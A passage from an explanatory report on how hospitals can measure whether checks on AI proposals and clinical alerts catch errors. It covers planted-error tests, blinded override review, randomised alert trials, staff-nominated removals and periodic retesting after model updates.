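Ordinary records cannot show the catch rate, because nobody knows about the errors that everyone missed. A hospital can measure it by planting known errors in AI proposals for test patients, giving the proposals to clinicians with and without the step, and counting how many errors they catch. With 100 planted errors in each condition, the hospital could tell a catch rate of 40% from one of 60%, though the estimated gain would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

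Tests with planted errors tend to make a check seem more effective than it is. Clinicians who know about the test look harder, and whoever invents the errors may choose ones the check was designed to find. The test also makes errors more common, and clinicians probably search better when they keep finding them. If a tool makes ten mistakes a month and the hospital adds 100, clinicians have eleven times as many to find. The test may therefore greatly overstate how well the check works for an AI that is nearly always right.

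The Leapfrog Group, an American organisation that rates hospitals, uses a similar method to test ordering systems. Staff enter dangerous orders for made-up patients and record whether the software responds. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *How Are Alerts in Ambulatory CPOE Doing* (2021), the average score in a study of more than 2,300 hospitals rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018. The test is a good way to find missing warnings. But a hospital could get full marks with warnings that its doctors dismiss unread, because the test covers only the software.

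Reviewing overrides shows what happens with real patients. The fairest way to review them is to mix overridden and accepted proposals, hide the clinician's decision and the patient's outcome, and ask reviewers what they would have done. Reviewers who know that a patient bled, for example, will be inclined to think the dose was obviously too high. Even blinded reviewers see only the chart, so they may mark a clinician wrong for acting on something nobody recorded. Reviewers also disagree with each other, so the hospital should have two people review each case and report how often their verdicts differ.

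The override rate alone is much less useful, since many overrides are justified. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* reviews the burden that hospital software places on nurses. It recommends also tracking how many alerts people see, whether they can act on them, how long they take to respond, and what happens to patients afterwards.

### When a changed action is a poor guide

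Another common measure is how often a check changes the order, but this misses useful responses that leave the order as it was. In a survey of clinicians who used electronic prescribing, Weingart, Simchowitz and Shiman (2009) found that 63% had responded to an alert in the previous month by doing something other than stopping or changing the prescription. For example, a doctor might keep a drug and order a blood test. These were self-reports, and clinicians who write "will monitor" often don't follow through, so the hospital should check whether the test was done.

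*Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about AI. Studies usually record whether a clinician accepted or rejected a recommendation, but clinicians also follow part of one, or follow it only when the case is urgent. Even a wrong diagnosis from an AI may lead a doctor to order a test that helps the patient. The position paper doesn't show how often this happens, but its argument is still a good reason to record the patient's whole treatment for a sample of cases.

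A check can also change care a great deal without helping patients much. Many hospitals use alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients. With alerts, doctors consulted kidney specialists more often and gave more dialysis and fewer anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can damage the kidneys. Kidney injury worsened in fewer patients, but the death rate was no lower. A hospital that judged the alerts by the number of consultations would have overestimated how much they helped patients.

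Few evaluations measure what happens to patients. *How intervention studies measure the effectiveness of medication safety-related clinical decision support*, a systematic review of studies in primary and long-term care, lists only two that measured hospital admissions and two that measured deaths. Many more measured prescribing errors. Measuring errors is often reasonable, because serious injuries are too rare for a small study to measure reliably, but it means that *H* has to be guessed.

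The opposite problem is a check that hardly ever changes anything. Suppose the 20-second check alters one proposal in 20,000. At 10,000 proposals a month, it takes 111 hours of checking over two months to change one. If that proposal would have killed the patient, the time was well spent, but if it would have caused a mild rash, the hospital should drop the check. A year without a catch does not prove that the danger has gone, because even with no dangerous proposals in 120,000, the true rate could still be as high as one in 40,000.

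People can defend almost any step by pointing to a rare catastrophe, so the hospital should ask them exactly which catastrophe they mean and then include it in some test cases. If clinicians miss it with the step in place, the step doesn't protect against it, however severe the harm would be.

### What the step costs

Computer logs understate the time a pop-up takes because they record how long it was open, but not how long a doctor then needs to remember what they were doing before it appeared. Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, cite a health system where pop-ups appeared 53,106 times a month to hospital staff and took about 71 hours in all, or less than five seconds each on average. A fall in that average may also mean that clinicians have stopped reading the pop-ups.

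Postponing an alert may not save time. In *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, a study of record-system logs, clinicians who postponed a pop-up about smoking spent as long on it as those who completed it, partly because the pop-up came back. A hospital should therefore add up all the time a clinician spends on an alert for one patient, including each time it reappears.

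The average delay can be short even when a few patients wait a long time. A check could delay 9,990 orders by 20 seconds and ten orders by three days, and the average delay would be under five minutes. The Philadelphia block on warfarin and an antibiotic had this kind of effect. The hospital should look up every patient whose treatment came more than a few hours late and find out why.

Workarounds are harder to find because a successful one leaves a normal-looking record. Some still leave signs in the logs, such as identical typed reasons, reviews that last one second, or a sudden rise in orders that doctors enter by hand to avoid the AI pathway. To find others, such as the shared log-ins that followed the one-chart limit, someone has to watch people work and ask them about it without threatening punishment. A workaround may also be better for the patient. If doctors keep bypassing a check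 because it blocks the right dose, the hospital should fix the check.

Of a new step's drawbacks, hospitals are least likely to measure how much attention it takes away from other warnings. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review of medication safety, describes a British study in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts a shift overrode more of them, and felt less vigilant, than nurses who got fewer than 10. The difference may instead reflect sicker patients or busier wards. To find out what a new step does, a hospital has to give it to some clinicians and not others, then compare how the two groups respond to the warnings they both see.

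### Switching the step on and off at random

Comparing the months before and after a change is easier than randomising, and a careful hospital can learn from it. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* reports on an alert for patients with sinus infections. The alert first ran silently, so the software recorded when it would have appeared but didn't show it to clinicians. In that period, 7% of patients got the best antibiotic treatment, compared with 30% once clinicians could see the alert. Clinicians took a median of seven seconds to acknowledge it. As a control, the researchers also tracked advice on relieving symptoms, which they didn't expect the alert to affect. That advice hardly changed, which makes a general improvement in care a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out some other change specific to antibiotics.

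Research on the kidney alerts shows how non-randomised comparisons can mislead. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, the report of a randomised trial, reviews the earlier evidence. Seven of ten non-randomised studies had found better patient outcomes with the alerts. The three randomised trials were less favourable, and in one, from 2021, more patients at non-teaching hospitals died with the alerts than without them. A hospital that relied on the non-randomised studies could have installed the alerts with some confidence.

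NYU Langone Health in New York has made randomised tests of alerts fairly routine. *Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support* (Austrian, Mendoza and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of a flu vaccine alert that nurses accepted only 2% of the time. Interviews suggested that many nurses thought they couldn't order the vaccine without a doctor's signature. The team wrote a new version telling nurses they could, and randomly assigned about 4,000 patients to the old or new wording. The old alert appeared 23.6 times per patient per day and the new one 23.1 times, so the wording made almost no difference.

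The team then found that nurses had been dismissing the alert without realising that it would reappear the next time they filed their notes. The team removed the dismiss button, so nurses had to order the vaccine or give a reason for not ordering it, and firings fell to 8.4 per patient per day. A later version let nurses postpone the alert and turned it off in unsuitable places such as the recovery room, and firings fell to 7.3.

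| Version | Firings per patient per day | Vaccination compliance at discharge |
|---|---|---|
| Original and new wording (randomised) | 23.6 and 23.1 | 90.8% |
| No dismiss button | 8.4 | 87.7% |
| Nurses can postpone it; some units excluded | 7.3 | 89.0% |

Nurses had about 16 fewer interruptions per patient per day, and vaccination fell only slightly. Austrian and colleagues did not randomise the last two versions because they thought the improvement was obvious, so nobody can tell whether the drop in vaccination came from the redesign or from the time of year. The vaccination figures exist because the team had specified safety measures before each change.

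A second NYU test shows that randomising a few clinics can easily leave the groups unequal. The team gave three groups of outpatient practices different messages about helping patients stop smoking. In the first round, clinicians accepted the message about extra income 27% of the time and the one about medical evidence 21% of the time, but those groups' acceptance rates were already 26% and 21% before the messages changed. After allowing for differences between practices, the researchers found no significant difference between the messages, although the intervals were too wide to rule out a fairly large one. The hospital should therefore measure the groups beforehand and randomise individual clinicians where it can.

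Randomising each order separately would be a mistake. A doctor who sees a check on half of their orders may become more careful with the rest, or may come to rely on the check and be less careful when it doesn't appear. Either change would distort the comparison.

Even a good test will usually be too small to show whether the check reduces injuries. Suppose one in 20 uncaught errors injures a patient, and half of the 10,000 monthly proposals in the worked example get the check. Over a year, the hospital would expect 24 injuries from the checked proposals and 36 from the unchecked ones. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eight. The hospital should therefore base its decision on errors caught and good changes lost, and watch for injuries as a warning sign.

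*Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* reports that NYU completed ten such tests in a year for $350,000, or $35,000 each. The full check in the worked example would take about 670 hours of clinicians' time a year. At an assumed $100 an hour, a test that led the hospital to drop the check would pay for itself in just over six months. The Philadelphia trial showed that a safety step can itself put patients at risk, which weakens the objection hospitals sometimes raise that switching one off is unethical.

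### Getting rid of stupid stuff

Most hospitals already have many steps that nobody has tested. In October 2017 Hawaii Pacific Health, which runs four hospitals, asked all its employees to nominate anything in the electronic record that was badly designed, unnecessary or "just plain stupid". *Getting Rid of Stupid Stuff* (Ashton, 2018) describes the results after about a year.

Some nominations exposed simple mistakes. Nurses on an adolescent ward saw a row for describing the umbilical cord, because nobody had set it to disappear after the first month of life. Nurses caring for newborns had to click three times for every nappy to record that the baby was incontinent. Staff had put up with these problems for years because nobody had asked them about it.

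The item that took the most time was a row the hospitals had added years earlier, where nurses and aides clicked once to confirm that they had looked in on each patient every hour. Each entry took 24 seconds, and together they used about 1,700 hours a month, roughly the working time of ten full-time nurses. The clicks had become automatic and did not always match the care that patients got, so the hospitals removed the row. It was bureaucratic friction because a click was no longer good evidence that someone had checked on the patient.

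Nurses made 146 requests and physicians 42. By the time Ashton wrote, the hospitals had completed 87 of these requests and found 26 impossible. They also removed ten of the twelve most frequent alerts for physicians, because physicians were ignoring them. That was probably sensible, but being ignored shows only that an alert isn't working. If the alert concerns a real danger, the hospital may need to fix it rather than remove it. Ashton doesn't report whether the changes affected patients, and says it was too early to see any improvement in staff engagement. Building Trust's *Hawaii Pacific Health*, an account from about 18 months into the programme, says that staff had also begun to question clinical protocols, but it gives no outcome figures either.

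The American Medical Association built a training module on the idea, and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York published a protocol for an extended version called *Beyond Getting Rid of Stupid Stuff in the Electronic Health Record (Beyond-GROSS)*. The American Medical Informatics Association leads a broader effort, 25×5, which aims to cut the U.S. documentation burden by 25% in five years.

Vanderbilt University Medical Center turned alert review into a competition called Clickbusters, with points and prizes. Volunteers chose alerts from an inventory and reviewed each in ten steps, including reading comments from people who had overridden it, checking the medical evidence, and asking whether the alert should exist. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) reports that two three-month rounds covered 84 of 419 alerts and cut weekly firings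 by more than 70,000, or 15%. Volunteers removed some alerts, changed others, and left some alone because they could not be improved (*VUMC Clickbusters program helps reduce EHR alerts*, VUMC News, 2022).

Only about 9% of Vanderbilt's firings had interrupted anyone, so interruptions could have fallen by much more or much less than 15%. All these programmes also share a bias, because staff notice the steps that annoy them but can't see the injuries those steps prevent. Nominations are an excellent way to find candidates for removal, but the hospital still has to estimate *e* and *H* before it removes anything that guards against serious harm.

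### Finding the alerts that misfire

A hospital with a thousand alerts can't examine each one closely. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, describe a quicker method that they developed at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. It has three stages:

1. **Screen.** List every alert and decide which to study. The Mayo team chose pop-ups that hospital staff had overridden in the first half of 2023, and left out drug interaction and allergy warnings.
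2. **Identify.** Rank the alerts by number of overrides and look for any whose frequency has at least doubled or halved. Show the worst to a panel of clinicians and technical staff, and interview users about any that the panel cannot explain.
3. **Correct.** Decide which to fix first, change when they appear or who sees them, and give each an owner.

Eleven of about 1,500 pop-up alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Clinicians overrode one of them 99% of the time. It warned that nobody had verified the patient's pre-admission medicines, and the panel found that it appeared when a doctor opened the medicine list before the pharmacist had finished with it. Nurses overrode another, which prompted them to arrange a suicide assessment, 98% of the time. Any diagnosis of depression in the patient's history triggered it, whatever the reason for admission, and it had no button for ordering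 the assessment. If the hospital had removed alerts based on override rate alone, it would have deleted this suicide alert instead of repairing it.

About half of the interruptions related to regulations or compliance. It is worth checking what the regulation says, because hospitals often treat these interruptions as untouchable. In Hawaii, an emergency doctor asked why staff printed a summary of each visit and scanned it back in. They did it to get the patient's signature, which the organisation found it didn't need after consulting its lawyers and other health systems.

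The Mayo method measures overrides, so it can't detect alerts that clinicians wrongly follow or dangers that have no alert. Al Wahsh and colleagues also did not measure patient outcomes, and they recommended redesigning one alert but did not report how it performed afterwards. The method is still a cheap and quick way to decide where to look first, because it used software the hospital already had and a panel that already met.

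### From a named error to a removal date

Before adding a step, a hospital should name the error the step is meant to stop. "Safer use of AI" is too vague, because no result could show that the step had failed. A more specific description would be "The tool proposes a full dose of enoxaparin from an old kidney result when today's creatinine clearance is below 30 mL/min." Staff can count errors of this kind, plant them among test patients, and report them to the people who maintain the tool.

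A hospital may be able to remove the error without interrupting anyone. The obvious fix is to make the tool fetch the newest kidney result before it calculates a dose. A better default or a clearer display may reduce other errors, as patient photographs apparently reduced wrong-patient orders. But a redesign that doesn't interrupt anyone also needs testing. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* found randomised evidence only for alerts that interrupt, and none for passive alerts. Clinicians in the tobacco study responded far more to pop-ups than to passive reminders, so replacing a pop-up with a passive flag may have much the same effect as switching it off.

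If the error remains, the hospital can run the new check silently for a few weeks, as Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston does with new alerts. This shows how often the check would appear and how often the proposal behind it is wrong, which gives *p*, before the check takes up any clinician's time. The next step is a pilot with a random half of the clinicians. The hospital should write down beforehand what result would end it, because people who have spent months building a check will otherwise find reasons to keep it. Such a result could be a gain of less than ten points on planted errors, or any patient waiting more than four hours for an urgent drug.

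The step should also have a removal date, when it switches off unless someone shows that it still works. Khan and Schnipper's interviews at Brigham and Women's show how slow removal can be without one. Staff were supposed to revisit alerts after six months but had not kept this up. Each month, a team looked at alerts that clinicians accepted 1% of the time or less. It had to take proposed removals to the committees that had requested the alerts, and the committees were often reluctant. The hospital retired zero to two alerts a month out of thousands. At that rate, retiring 200 would take more than eight years.

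The people Khan and Schnipper interviewed also disagreed about what success meant. Administrators counted an alert as successful if it appeared when it was programmed to, while clinicians wanted it to change care. Only 22 people took part, and most of those invited never replied, so these views may not be typical. Still, setting a removal date forces the two sides to agree on what counts as success, because somebody has to say what evidence would justify renewing the step. If the step guards against a rare catastrophe, the hospital should retest it with planted errors when the date arrives and keep it in place until the results are in.

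Some changes should prompt a hospital to test a step sooner than planned. One of Mayo's alerts warned when a patient's isolation precautions did not match their infection. In April 2023 its overrides rose sharply, to almost 10% of the total, although nobody had changed its logic. The hospital had just ended universal masking for COVID-19, and at the site with most of the overrides, many of the nurses were new and thought that policing isolation was not their job. Replacing an AI model can also make a check ineffective if staff designed the check around the old model's mistakes.

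Little published evidence exists on how to retest a check after a model update, but the worked example suggests what to measure. The hospital can run the new model silently on 500 recent cases and have reviewers judge its proposals blind. Ten wrong proposals would suggest an error rate of about 1% to 4%, so the check on the riskiest cases is probably still worth having. One wrong proposal would suggest a rate below about 1%, and the hospital should then recalculate the net benefit. It should also test whether the errors still fall among the cases that the risk score picks out, because a new model may make fewer errors but make them in cases the score does not pick out.
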